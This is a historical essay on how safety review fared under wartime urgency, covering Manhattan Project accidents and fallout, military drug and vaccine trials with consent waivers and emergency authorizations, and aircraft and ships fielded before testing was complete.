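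The first Hanford reactor began running at power just after midnight on 27 September 1944. About three hours later it started to lose power, and then it shut down. Fermi and others worked out that fission was producing xenon-135, a gas that absorbs the neutrons needed to sustain a chain reaction. While the reactor was off, the xenon decayed, and the reaction could start again until more xenon built up. Engineers solved the problem by loading uranium into extra tubes beyond the original 1,500. The reactor eventually ran steadily with about 1,950 tubes in use, according to Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start up*. Operators unloaded the first irradiated fuel on Christmas Day.

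Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. In a recollection published by the Nuclear Museum, a DuPont scientist said that he and the engineer George Graves warned a senior manager that the reactor would probably fall short of its design power. The shielding blocks that the fuel passed through were about to leave for Hanford, and the company accepted some delay to change them. Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure* also credits Graves, and adds that the physicist John Wheeler had warned that xenon or something similar might poison the reaction. The notes in Physics Today credit another engineer, Worthington, who considered a one-third margin normal practice in chemical engineering.

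If Worthington's version is right, the margin protected the reactor from a problem its author had not foreseen. A calculation like Bethe's can only address a danger someone has already thought of. DuPont was one of the builders, so this was not independent evaluation, but its engineers had different habits from the physicists and the authority to change the design. The danger was mainly to the plutonium supply, since a reactor that stopped would not have poisoned anybody.

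### The deaths of Daghlian and Slotin

The Los Alamos staff who handled plutonium had much less protection. A lump of plutonium becomes critical when each fission causes, on average, at least one more. Placing neutron-reflecting material around it can push it past that point, releasing a deadly burst of radiation. Experimenters measured how close a core was to becoming critical by stacking this material around it by hand.

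Shortly before the first bomb test, the physicist Robert Wilson learned that someone had switched off the radiation counter during a stacking experiment. When it was switched back on, it lit up at once. Wilson thought a few more cubes could have made the stack lethal. APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014) describes how he raged about it to Oppenheimer. But Wilson had to leave for the test site the next day and let the matter drop. He later believed that pursuing it might have saved two lives.

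Harry Daghlian was the first to die. On 21 August 1945, working alone at night, he was building a wall of tungsten carbide blocks around a plutonium core when it went critical. Louis Slotin died after an accident with the same core nine months later, when the screwdriver he was using to hold apart two halves of a beryllium shell slipped. One of several other people in the room, quoted in the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*, saw a blue light and felt a wave of heat before Slotin pulled the pieces apart. The US Atomic Energy Commission's *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* (1971) attributes both accidents to stacking a reflector by hand.

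After Slotin's accident, the laboratory stopped hand assembly until it had a building for doing the work by remote control. It could have made this change sooner, since previous incidents had shown which controls were missing, and Hanford's chemical plant, where the radiation was too strong for people to enter, had used remote operation during the war.

Daghlian's fatal accident happened six days after Japan announced its surrender, and Slotin's more than nine months after, so no battle depended on either man's experiment. Wartime hurry probably stopped Wilson from pressing his complaint, and the working habits it created lasted into peacetime.

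### Fallout from the Trinity test

The project exploded its first bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in a test called Trinity. Officials scheduled it to coincide with Truman's arrival at the Potsdam conference with Stalin and Churchill. The explosion was about four times as strong as some at Los Alamos had expected, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*.

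The Manhattan Project reviewed the danger of fallout from the Trinity test and prepared for it. In the weeks before the test, the Los Alamos physicists Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee warned that radioactive dust could fall on people downwind. In response, the project's chief medical officer, Stafford Warren, and the head of the laboratory's health group, Louis Hempelmann, sent out teams with radiation meters, and the Army kept soldiers and trucks ready to evacuate nearby communities.

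But the plan depended on residents not knowing about it. Nobody told them to stay indoors, cover their water or keep their animals from grazing. Afterwards the Army announced that an ammunition store had exploded. The teams found high radiation readings northeast of the site, including near a ranch house missing from their maps, yet the Army evacuated no one. Five days after the test Warren told Groves that the dust had been potentially very dangerous over a band almost 90 miles long. He recommended that any similar test take place where nobody lived within 150 miles.

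Warren was candid with Groves but did not write to the ranchers, who could have told him that many families in the area drank rainwater collected from their roofs and ate food they had raised themselves. These families could have swallowed radioactive dust as well as being exposed to it from outside. A 2010 study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention pointed out that earlier assessments of the test had left out these internal doses.

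The National Cancer Institute published a fuller reconstruction in 2020. Its researchers estimated that the fallout would cause between a few hundred and about 1,000 cancers over the lifetimes of the more than half a million people who lived in New Mexico in 1945. The estimate relies on sparse measurements from 1945, and that many extra cancers would be very hard to detect among those the same people would have had anyway. Congress first made people downwind of Trinity eligible for federal compensation in 2025.

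The United States moved its next nuclear tests to the Pacific, where people also lived downwind. The 1954 Castle Bravo test was much larger than a closed calculation had predicted. As a result, its fallout reached people who had no part in the programme, including residents of atolls in the Marshall Islands and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that year.

### The plutonium injections

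In 1944, workers were beginning to handle plutonium in quantity, and it is dangerous inside the body. Doctors in Hempelmann's health group could measure how much a worker excreted, but they could not tell from this how much remained in the body. To find out, project doctors decided to inject known amounts into hospital patients and measure how much they excreted.

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors injected 18 people with plutonium at hospitals in Tennessee, New York State, Illinois and California. A presidential body, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, documented the injections in its 1995 report. The first patient was Ebb Cade, a construction worker in hospital at Oak Ridge, the project's uranium site, after a car accident. The doctors did not expect any of the patients to benefit. The committee found no evidence that the wartime patients knew what they were receiving or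 had agreed to it. Doctors had chosen many of them in the belief that they would die soon, but several lived for years, and a few for decades.

The plutonium injections were safety research in a narrow sense. The doctors responsible for health on the project ran them, and the results helped the project set limits for its own workers. The harm fell on patients whom nobody on the project had a duty to protect. An outside hospital board might have asked about consent, but even the word "plutonium" was secret.

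The war only partly explains this, because most of the injections took place after Japan's surrender. The committee also found that officials later kept such experiments secret partly to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment. In 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that replaced the project, gave these reasons in an instruction to withhold documents on human experiments.

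### How far dissent travelled

Some scientists worried more about the bomb's use than about accidents. The physicist Niels Bohr argued in a memorandum of July 1944 that secrecy could not last and that openness was the way to avoid an arms race. Bohr was famous enough to see both Roosevelt and Churchill, but he persuaded neither to adopt his plan. Ord believes that Roosevelt saw its potential and that Churchill blocked it.

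Dissenters without that kind of access had to use the chain of command. In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, argued against a surprise attack on Japan. The Franck Report predicted an arms race and proposed first demonstrating the bomb to other nations in an uninhabited place. Compton passed it to Stimson's office with a covering note that criticised it. Days later a panel of four senior scientists, including Compton and Oppenheimer, said they could not think of a demonstration likely to end the war. There is no good evidence that Truman read the Franck Report.

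Szilard then wrote a petition to the president, and by 17 July about 70 scientists in Chicago had signed it. It asked Truman to weigh the danger of an arms race and not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the surrender terms and refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels, from Compton to Groves's staff, who delivered it to Stimson's office around 1 August. Truman was abroad and did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

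Szilard had also asked Teller to sign. Teller declined in a letter, which Wellerstein reproduces, because he did not think it was his place to decide how the military used the weapon. He did feel entitled to fight the secrecy about the broad issues, since people needed the facts to see that another war might be fatal. He sent a copy of the letter to Oppenheimer.

The people who wrote these documents had no power to delay anything, so neither document was a safety review. Congress might have given them that power, but it did not know about the bomb. Wellerstein estimates that fewer than a dozen people had any say in wartime policy on the bomb, and writes that no one in power took the Chicago proposals seriously.

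### Which dangers closed review caught

Closed review plausibly works best against dangers to the project itself and worst against dangers to outsiders. The cases above mostly fit this guess.

| Danger | Who stood to suffer | Could those who saw the danger stop or change the work? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition of the air | Everyone | Yes, through Compton | Correctly ruled out |
| Reactor failure at Hanford | The project | Yes, DuPont controlled the design | Spare tubes solved it |
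| Criticality accidents | Laboratory staff | Yes, through the laboratory's managers | Two deaths before hand assembly stopped |
| Trinity fallout | Residents downwind | They could advise and monitor | No warning or evacuation |
| Plutonium injections | Hospital patients | The doctors ran the experiment | 18 people injected |

Two of these cases don't fit the pattern neatly. Daghlian and Slotin were insiders with scarce skills, yet the laboratory failed to protect them. The project carefully checked the risk of atmospheric ignition, which would have killed every outsider on Earth. But ignition would also have killed the physicists and ended the project, so self-interest was enough to get the calculation done.

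Closed review probably worked when a fault would have stopped the programme. A reactor that didn't run could not make plutonium, whereas the programme continued after both criticality deaths, and fallout from the Trinity test did not delay the bombs dropped on Japan three weeks later. People harmed in these ways needed someone outside the project to complain to, and because of the secrecy they had nobody.

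The scientists' expertise may also explain part of the pattern. Physicists ran Los Alamos, and they were better at assessing whether the bomb could ignite nitrogen in the atmosphere than whether fallout would contaminate ranchers' drinking water. But ignorance cannot explain why the project did not warn New Mexico residents. Warren and Hempelmann knew enough about the danger to prepare an evacuation, and a warning would have exposed the secret project.

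## What happened to the testing of drugs and vaccines for soldiers?

Military medicine differed from the Manhattan Project because an outside reviewer already existed when the United States entered the Second World War. In 1937 a company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, which killed 107 people, many of them children. Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. The Act required manufacturers to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it, according to the FDA's *1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*, an agency history.

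This requirement was law, so no general could drop it, but it had gaps. The Act exempted drugs that experts were still investigating, and it did not require proof that a drug worked. Congress began requiring that proof in 1962, along with informed consent from patients in drug trials, according to the FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments*. A separate 1902 law covered vaccines, and the Public Health Service licensed their makers.

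### Penicillin under one committee

Penicillin was so scarce in 1941 that doctors in Oxford recovered it from a patient's urine and injected it again. The patient died when the supply ran out. Three years later, manufacturers made 2.3 million doses for the Normandy landings, according to National Geographic's *How World War II put penicillin into every pharmacy*.

In the United States, the wartime Committee on Medical Research paid for the clinical trials of penicillin, and a committee of the National Research Council ran them. According to BU Today's *Administering healing* (2006), the second committee's chairman, the Boston physician Chester Keefer, decided which patients got the limited supply and became known as the "czar" of penicillin. Most of the drug went to the armed forces, and civilians' doctors had to apply to Keefer for some of the rest. The committee favoured infections that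 other drugs had failed to cure and penicillin seemed likely to. Chosen investigators got the drug free but had to report their results. *Penicillin and the American Public* describes tight control over both who could run trials and who could be treated.

This system produced evidence quickly. In August 1943 Keefer and colleagues published results for 500 patients in a leading medical journal, although the government kept much of the work on producing penicillin secret. But a single committee's mistake could also deny patients an effective treatment. Early results convinced Keefer's committee that penicillin did not work against bacterial endocarditis, a heart infection that was nearly always fatal, and it stopped supplying the drug for that disease. The Brooklyn physician Leo Loewe could correct the mistake only because he got penicillin directly from the manufacturer Pfizer. He used larger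 doses and in early 1944 reported seven successes in a row.

The war left penicillin with more safety review than before. Manufacturers grew it from mould, and batches varied in strength and purity. During the war the government was the main buyer and could refuse a bad batch. Ordinary civilian sales, which began in the spring of 1945, would end that control. That July, Congress required the FDA to certify each batch as safe and effective before sale, much as it had done for insulin in 1941. The FDA kept certifying batches of antibiotics until the 1980s.

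### Hepatitis in the yellow fever vaccine

The army's vaccine against yellow fever, a mosquito-borne viral disease, did far more harm. The Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity, supplied it free. The foundation's laboratory grew a weakened virus in cultures containing human blood serum and added serum to stabilize the vaccine. Some blood donors carried hepatitis B, a liver infection that nobody could yet test for.

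Mixing serum from many donors made contamination much more likely. If one donor in 100 is a carrier, serum from a single donor has a 1 percent chance of carrying the virus, but a pool from 24 donors has a 21 percent chance (1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.21). Thomas, Lorenzetti and Spragins (2013), in *Mortality and Morbidity Among Military Personnel and Civilians During the 1930s*, describe three of the worst lots, which drew on 24 donors. The year before, one of them had had jaundice, a yellowing of the skin that often indicates liver disease. That donor's 250 millilitres of serum could have gone into 250,000 doses.

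Many soldiers developed jaundice from March 1942 onward. Army hospitals admitted about 49,000 people with hepatitis that year, nearly all because of the vaccine, and their average stay was 49 days. Thomas and colleagues equate the loss to two and a half divisions. They cite one count of 84 deaths. According to the army's figures, nine lots of the vaccine made up 15 percent of the doses but caused 88 percent of the cases.

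Leonard Seeff and colleagues identified the virus four decades later by testing the blood of 597 veterans. They found hepatitis B antibodies in 97 percent of those who had become jaundiced after receiving vaccine from the suspect lots, 76 percent of those who had received it and stayed well, and 13 percent of those who had received a later vaccine without serum. *A serologic follow-up of the 1942 epidemic of post-vaccination hepatitis* (1987) estimates from these results that about 330,000 people may have been infected, more than six times the number who became visibly ill.

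Thomas and colleagues argue that the army and its advisers could have avoided the epidemic by reading the medical literature. In 1885 a German doctor reported that 191 shipyard workers developed jaundice after smallpox vaccination with material from human donors, while 500 who received material from another source did not. During the 1930s, doctors in England and Brazil saw jaundice after yellow fever vaccination. These warnings were less clear at the time than they look now. In 1937 the British researchers Findlay and MacCallum considered a hidden virus as the cause but thought the evidence against it was very strong. By 1940, however, Findlay had concluded that pooled human serum was the only possible source.

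Brazil had already switched to a safer vaccine made without serum, and the jaundice stopped. The Rockefeller Foundation knew this but kept using serum because the serum-free version had not completed field testing. Wilbur Sawyer and Johannes Bauer, the foundation scientists responsible, were cautious about the new vaccine's unknown faults but accepted a fault that others had already reported in the old one.

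The army also gave the vaccine to many people who were unlikely to need it. In June 1940 its advisers recommended vaccinating only personnel going to areas where yellow fever was suspected. After Pearl Harbor the armed forces decided to vaccinate everyone, because troops might move between continents at short notice and planners feared the disease could reach India. Sawyer was the leading authority on where yellow fever occurred, but Thomas and colleagues found no discussion of whether the army asked him about the risks and benefits of vaccinating all troops.

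The response was fast once the epidemic began. According to the National Library of Medicine, the vaccine had caused occasional jaundice before, and Sawyer and Bauer went to investigate immediately. On 15 April 1942, less than four weeks after sending investigators to California, the army's surgeon general halted use of the Rockefeller vaccine. A version without serum replaced it in May. Simmons (1943) assured a general in *Memo to McCloy about Yellow Fever* that no vaccine jaundice had occurred since.

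But hepatitis took two to five months to appear, and the foundation had supplied 7 million doses by early April. Sawyer was investigating his own organization's product, so the evaluation was not independent. *Jaundice in Army Personnel in the Western Region of the United States* (Sawyer, Meyer and colleagues, 1944), the final report, still openly blamed the serum. The army had a strong reason to want the truth, because the vaccine was putting its soldiers in hospital.

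### Waiving consent in the Gulf War

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the US defence department wanted to protect its troops from nerve gas and botulinum toxin, a deadly bacterial poison. It chose two products that the FDA had not approved for these purposes. Pyridostigmine bromide is a tablet that, taken before exposure, makes the standard nerve-gas antidotes work better. Doctors already prescribed it in much higher doses for a muscle disease. Botulinum toxoid is a vaccine that laboratory workers had received for more than 20 years. Researchers could not ethically expose volunteers to nerve gas, so the evidence that the tablets worked came from animals.

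The law required informed consent for unapproved drugs unless the experts giving them deemed it "not feasible". The FDA had applied this exception to patients who could not communicate a decision, such as those who were unconscious. The defence department wanted it to cover combat as well. It argued that commanders could neither excuse a soldier from a mission for refusing a drug nor send that soldier into nerve gas unprotected.

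On 21 December 1990 the FDA agreed and issued an interim rule that let the department request waivers of consent. Each request could cover one drug in one military operation, and a review board had to have approved the drug's use without consent. The FDA could grant the waiver only if no satisfactory alternative existed and withholding the drug would be against the soldiers' interests. Each waiver expired when the operation ended, or after a year if it was not renewed.

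*The History of the Interim Rule*, a chapter of a study by the research institute RAND, points out that the department could have claimed that the drug law did not apply to it. It chose to involve a civilian agency, perhaps partly to gain legitimacy. At a meeting in August, FDA officials asked who would decide if they refused a product the department wanted. Nobody answered, and the question never arose in practice because the FDA had granted both waivers by 8 January 1991.

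Three days later Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued on behalf of an anonymous soldier. A district court dismissed the case within three weeks, mainly because it considered the matter a military decision that judges should not review. In *John Doe v. Louis W. Sullivan* (1991), the D.C. Circuit disagreed on that point. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that courts could decide whether a civilian agency had exceeded its powers, even if the subject was war. But she found the words "not feasible" ambiguous and the FDA's interpretation reasonable, so the soldier lost. The ruling came in July, more than four months after the ceasefire. The court also noted that neither the department's requests nor the FDA's decisions had to be public, so soldiers might not learn of a waiver until after they had taken the drug.

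### Missing records and Gulf War illness

The safeguards worked badly in the field. The FDA had granted the pyridostigmine waiver on the understanding that the department would tell all military personnel about the drug's risks and benefits. The air war began nine days later, and many of them never received the information. In the department's survey, 47 percent of respondents said they had received inadequate information, according to the FDA's *Letter from Department of Health and Human Services to Edward D. Martin* (1997).

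More than 250,000 people took pyridostigmine, but the Defense Department could not produce records of who they were. One of the better surveys covered 41,650 soldiers in a single corps. About half reported side effects, most of them tolerable, and the tablets led to 483 visits to medical stations.

About 8,000 people received the botulinum vaccine. The military did not note the vaccination in their permanent records because the list of vaccinated units was classified. The chief surgeon in the Gulf later explained that the pattern of vaccination might have revealed how commanders planned to use their troops. This was a plausible reason for secrecy during the war, but the list was still classified in 1997.

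Commanders in the Gulf had too little botulinum vaccine for everyone, so they made vaccination voluntary, apparently without telling the Pentagon until the fighting was over. This undercuts the argument for waiving consent, at least for the vaccine, because if medics could offer soldiers a choice on the eve of battle, obtaining consent was feasible.

Many veterans later developed lasting fatigue, pain and problems with memory or concentration, and two expert panels disagreed about why. The Research Advisory Committee on Gulf War Veterans' Illnesses, in *Gulf War Illness and the Health of Gulf War Veterans* (2008), blamed pyridostigmine and pesticides. Scientific American's *Gulf War syndrome is the real deal* (2008) reported the committee's conclusion that the illness affected at least 174,000 people, a quarter of those who served. The Institute of Medicine, an independent scientific body,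 reviewed the same evidence in 2010 and found that neither human nor animal studies established any drug or chemical as the cause.

*Note on the Publication of the United States Institute of Medicine report*, by the British Central Advisory Committee on Pensions and Compensation, sides with the Institute and observes that the other advisory committee had not reviewed all the literature and included lay members and political appointees. The note is not neutral either, since it defends the long-standing position of the British defence ministry, which pays compensation to veterans.

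A later review, the National Academies' *Gulf War and Health* (2016), accepts that the illness is real and not psychosomatic but considers it unlikely that anyone will now identify a single definitive cause. Researchers have not established whether pyridostigmine contributed, partly because they cannot reconstruct who was exposed to what. Keeping records would have cost far less than the research into veterans' health, on which the US government had spent more than $500 million by 2014.

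Lack of time explains only some of these failures. In Bosnia in 1996 the department asked soldiers for consent before giving them an unapproved vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis, a brain infection. Even so, auditors found no record of the vaccine in the permanent files of 141 out of 588 recipients.

Congress changed the law in 1998 so that only the president could waive consent for troops. The FDA's *Human Drugs and Biologics; Determination That Informed Consent Is NOT Feasible* (1999) revoked the 1990 rule and set stricter standards for the president to apply. The Defense Department now had to give each soldier an information sheet, train medical staff and publish a notice of any waiver. The FDA also proposed accepting animal evidence for drugs against poisons that nobody could ethically test on people. It approved pyridostigmine against the nerve agent soman on that basis in 2003,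 12 years after the war.

### The anthrax vaccine and the first emergency authorization

In 1998 the defence department began compulsory vaccination against anthrax, a bacterium whose spores an enemy could spread through the air. The vaccine had been licensed since 1970, so it did not seem to need a waiver. But the main trial had involved mill workers, who mostly caught anthrax through the skin, and included too few cases of inhaled anthrax to measure protection against that form.

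Several service members and civilian contractors sued anonymously. In *John Doe #1 v. Rumsfeld* (2003), Judge Emmet Sullivan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia treated the vaccine as unapproved for inhaled anthrax and stopped compulsory vaccination. Eight days later the FDA declared the vaccine effective against all forms of the disease, and Sullivan suspended his order. But in October 2004 he threw out the FDA's decision because the agency had not given the public a proper chance to comment. He also ruled that compulsory vaccination was illegal without informed consent or a presidential waiver, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe #1 v. Rumsfeld*.

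The United States was again at war in Iraq, but this time the soldiers won in court, probably because the statute was clearer. In 1991 the FDA could stretch the meaning of "not feasible", but the 1998 law allowed only the president to waive consent, and he had not done so.

The defence department did not ask for a presidential waiver and instead used a new law. Congress had created the emergency use authorization for military emergencies in 2003 and extended it to civilian ones in the Project BioShield Act of 2004. The process begins when the secretary of defence, health or homeland security determines that an emergency exists or could arise. The health secretary then declares that circumstances justify emergency use. After that, the FDA may authorize a product if it meets four tests:

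- The threat can cause a serious or life-threatening disease or condition.
- The available evidence makes it reasonable to believe that the product may be effective.
- The known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks.
- No adequate, approved alternative is available.

This standard is easier to meet than the normal one, which requires substantial evidence that a product works, usually from controlled trials. But for an unapproved product, the law requires the FDA to ensure, as far as practicable, that recipients know its risks and their right to refuse it, and that someone monitors and reports harmful reactions.

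| | Gulf War rule of 1990 | Emergency use law of 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | FDA, at the defence department's request | FDA, after a declaration by the health secretary |
| Evidence | FDA weighs it, with no fixed threshold | Product may be effective, and benefits outweigh risks |
| Consent | FDA can waive it | Recipients can refuse; only the president can remove this right, and only for troops |
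| Public notice | Not required | FDA must publish each authorization |
| End date | After a year or when the operation ends; renewable | When the declaration ends, originally after at most a year; renewable |

The FDA issued the first emergency use authorization on 27 January 2005, for the anthrax vaccine. The deputy defence secretary had determined that there was a significant potential for an attack, though none had taken place. Soldiers could refuse the vaccine without punishment, and defence officials later said that about half did. In April Sullivan modified the injunction to allow voluntary vaccination under the authorization. The FDA reapproved the vaccine that December, this time after taking public comments, and the authorization lapsed in January 2006. The defence department later made the vaccine compulsory again for troops at higher risk.

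A law passed in December 2017 extended emergency authorizations to other imminent, life-threatening dangers to US forces, such as blood loss from battlefield wounds. It also required the FDA to speed up its review of the military's priority medical products and meet regularly with the defence department about them. An earlier proposal would have let the department authorize unapproved products itself, but Congress left that decision with the FDA. In 2018 the FDA authorized a French freeze-dried plasma for military use where ordinary plasma was unavailable or impractical.

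### Does an emergency path make exceptions routine?

The Gulf War provides the best argument for a written emergency procedure. Officials made the 1990 rule in about four months while troops were already deploying, and had days to carry out the waivers. If the rules exist before a war, officials have time to prepare information sheets and record-keeping systems. Opponents can also argue about how much evidence to require when nobody is waiting for the drug.

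An authorization can also be easier to correct than a permanent approval. In 2020 the FDA authorized the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for some patients with covid-19, then withdrew the authorization 11 weeks later after new evidence no longer supported its use. The agency can also ask for more evidence than the law requires. For covid vaccines, it asked for evidence of at least 50 percent effectiveness and a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose. The FDA has this control because companies ordinarily cannot sell new drugs without approval. No US law requires government approval before a company releases a frontier AI model, so an emergency exemption modelled on this one would have no requirement to relax.

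Critics reply that officials will use an exception more often if it is easy to use. The anthrax authorization came three months after the department lost in court and was based on the possibility of an attack. In 2013 Congress removed the one-year limit on emergency declarations, which now last until the health secretary ends them. During the pandemic the FDA authorized hundreds of products, and many authorizations outlasted the federal public health emergency, which ended in May 2023. Early use can also weaken the evidence that would support full approval. After the FDA authorized the first covid vaccines, their makers offered them to trial volunteers who had received a placebo, which ended the long-term comparison between vaccine and placebo.

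The number of authorizations is a poor measure of how much safety was lost, because many were for diagnostic tests during a pandemic in which having no test was also dangerous. It matters more whether products are later held to the ordinary standard, as the anthrax vaccine was, and whether people can refuse them until then. Soldiers kept that right in at least one serious test, when the defence department waited until the FDA had fully approved a covid vaccine, in August 2021, before making vaccination compulsory. The president could have waived the right months earlier.

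## What happened when aircraft, ships and vehicles were fielded before testing was finished?

During the Second World War, the United States ordered some aircraft in bulk before anyone had flown them. This is an example of concurrency, which means starting production before tests are complete. Concurrency differs from a waiver because the testing still happens, but by the time testers find a fault, the factory may have built it into hundreds of machines.

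Starting production before testing ends saves time. Suppose that testing a new truck takes 12 months and that a factory can build 50 a month. An army that starts the factory immediately has 600 trucks when the tests end, while an army that waits has none. If the tests then reveal a fault that takes 200 hours per truck to repair, mechanics face 120,000 hours of work. In a war, a year's head start may be worth that work. The gamble fails if nobody can repair the fault, or if the fault kills drivers before the tests reveal it. The army can limit its losses by building slowly at first. At five trucks a month, it would have only 60 to repair.

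### The B-29 bomber

Boeing's B-29 was a long-range bomber with several new features, including pressurized cabins and remotely controlled guns. It first flew on 21 September 1942. By then the army had ordered more than 1,500, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Development of the Boeing B-29* calls the early order a "bold wartime gamble".

The B-29's riskiest part was its engine, the Wright R-3350. It first ran in 1937, but its maker, Curtiss-Wright, preferred to mass-produce two established engines and never put the new one through a full test programme. HistoryNet adds that in 1939 the company moved engineers to a very complicated 42-cylinder engine, then moved them back when the B-29 became urgent. The neglect began as a commercial decision before the United States entered the war, and the rush to build the bomber left no chance to make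 up for the missed testing.

The B-29's engines overheated and caught fire, especially above 25,000 feet. Eddie Allen, who flew the first two prototypes, was probably the best-qualified test pilot in the country. His colleague Bob Robbins recalls in *Eddie Allen and the B-29* that insurers charged manufacturers less if Allen made a new aircraft's first flight. On 18 February 1943 the second prototype caught fire in the air and crashed into a meatpacking plant in Seattle. Allen and everyone else aboard died. The Washington Secretary of State's *Eddie Allen* puts the death toll at about 30, including people on the ground.

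After the crash, officials stopped the programme but did not cancel the production orders. The army took control of the programme and put Brigadier General Kenneth Wolfe in charge, according to In Flight USA's *Aviation Ancestery* (2012). After an investigation, engineers made extensive changes, mainly to prevent fuel leaks and fires. The surviving first prototype, nicknamed "The Flying Guinea Pig", then did much of the remaining test flying, according to Robbins's *The XB-29*.

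Factories began building the B-29 bomber before testing was finished. To keep the assembly lines moving, they built aircraft that they knew were out of date and left the corrections to mechanics elsewhere. Aeronautics Magazine's *More Expensive Than the Manhattan Project* reports that in early 1944 only 16 of the first 97 B-29s could fly and none was ready for combat. Each needed 54 changes, or more than 5,200 in all. The army brought more than 600 mechanics from Boeing's assembly lines to four freezing airfields in Kansas to make them. The first bombers, whose engines still overheated, left for India that spring and attacked Bangkok on 5 June 1944, less than 21 months after the B-29's first flight.

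The B-29 entered an air force in which accidents were already routine. The Army Air Forces recorded about 52,650 accidents in the continental United States between December 1941 and August 1945, and about 14,900 people died in them, or roughly 11 a day. Fielding aircraft before testing was finished explains only a small part of this. Most of the pilots were young and newly trained, and many died in well-tested designs. The B-29 had about 40 accidents per 100,000 flying hours at home, compared with about 30 for the older B-17 bomber and 245 for the P-39 fighter. But commanders used to such losses probably found it easier to accept a dangerous new engine.

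### Welded ships that cracked

American yards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, during the war, and saved time by welding the hulls instead of riveting them. The first ship took about eight months, and by 1943 a typical one took around six weeks. This concurrency was less deliberate, because builders were not waiting for the results of any particular test. They adopted welding on a vast scale before anyone understood how ordinary ship steel would behave in a large welded hull in cold water.

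In January 1943 the new tanker *Schenectady* broke almost in two while tied up at a dock in Oregon, in an air temperature of 23°F (−5°C). According to TWI, a British welding research organisation, its steel was of a quality that shipbuilders knew to be acceptable for riveted ships. A crack in a riveted ship usually stops at the edge of a plate, but a welded hull like the *Schenectady*'s is effectively one piece of steel, so a crack can keep going.

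A board of investigation convened by the Secretary of the Navy reported in 1946 that 970 of the 4,694 welded merchant ships it examined, or 21 percent, had suffered fractures. The ships included Liberty ships, tankers and other types. Most of the cracks did not endanger the ship. Docs Populi's *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality*, which defends the best-known wartime shipbuilder, emphasises that only 25 ships, or about one in 190, fractured completely. About eight ships and 26 lives were lost to fractures.

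The board traced the fractures to a combination of notches and steel that was brittle at the temperatures in which the ships sailed, not to welding alone. A notch is any sharp corner or flaw where stress concentrates. Designers had created some by giving cargo hatches square corners, and welders had left others in faulty seams. The rules for buying steel did not exclude brittle steel, which snaps at a notch where tougher steel would bend a little and survive.

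A suitable test, the Charpy test, already existed. It uses a pendulum to break a small notched bar and measures how much energy the steel absorbs. When researchers later ran it on plates from damaged ships, the results matched where cracks had started, spread and stopped. But researchers learned how much energy was enough partly by studying the ships that broke, so the yards can't fairly be accused of ignoring a clear warning.

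In 1943 Harry Truman's Senate committee was investigating a steel mill near Pittsburgh where employees had falsified test results. An official of the American Bureau of Shipping, which inspected materials for shipowners and insurers, told the committee that there were too few qualified independent inspectors. The reliability of the steel therefore depended almost entirely on the honesty of the mills.

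After the fractures, builders quickly rounded the hatch corners and added riveted strips, called crack arrestors, to stop cracks from crossing the hull. But they could not replace the steel in ships already at sea. In 1952 the tankers *Pendleton* and *Fort Mercer* broke in two in a storm off Massachusetts, and 13 men died. Both had the four arrestors that had been compulsory since the *Schenectady* broke, according to the Mariners' Museum. Later fractures gave no reason to amend the board's explanation, according to a letter accompanying Williams and Meyerson's *Investigation of Fracture in the Tanker Capitan*.

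The decision to build fast was still right. German submarines sank more than 1,000 Allied merchant ships in 1942, so waiting several years to understand brittle steel would have done far more harm than the fractures did. Testing the steel for brittleness might have delayed the programme very little, if anyone had known to require it.

### The Nimrod fitted for the Falklands

The Nimrod was a British maritime patrol aircraft developed from an airliner. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, the nearest usable British air base was on Ascension Island, more than 3,000 nautical miles away. Nimrods flying from there could patrol only about half that distance, so the Royal Air Force (RAF) wanted to refuel them in the air.

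According to the Avro Heritage Museum's *Falklands Crisis 1982 (1)*, the Ministry of Defence asked on 13 April how quickly engineers could install and prove a refuelling system. A converted aircraft flew on 27 April, and by 30 April, 18 days after work began, testers had cleared the system in flight. A committee of RAF officers could approve such changes in days instead of years, and nobody from the finance side attended until its last meeting.

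One member of that committee later recalled that the installation was primitive. Aircraft refuelling hose was scarce, so engineers ran hose meant for ground use through the fuselage. A senior engineer worried about fire during refuelling and would not guarantee the hose beyond 10,000 refuellings. The officer replied that he would be delighted if it lasted that long and would tell the crews not to smoke. Using the hose was a reasonable decision for a short war. The modified Nimrods were patrolling near the islands by early May.

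On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later, its crew received fire and smoke warnings. They turned towards Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded before they could land, killing all 14 people aboard. The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot pipe. The fire started in a compartment that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguisher.

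The official review of the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 identifies three design flaws, none of which dates from the rushed work of 1982. According to its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer introduced the hot duct in about 1969 and extended it in about 1979. The third flaw was the permanent refuelling system, fitted in about 1989, long after the Falklands emergency had ended. Engineers had years of peacetime to examine the aircraft in the new role the war had given it, but they did not see that the fuel and the duct were dangerous together.

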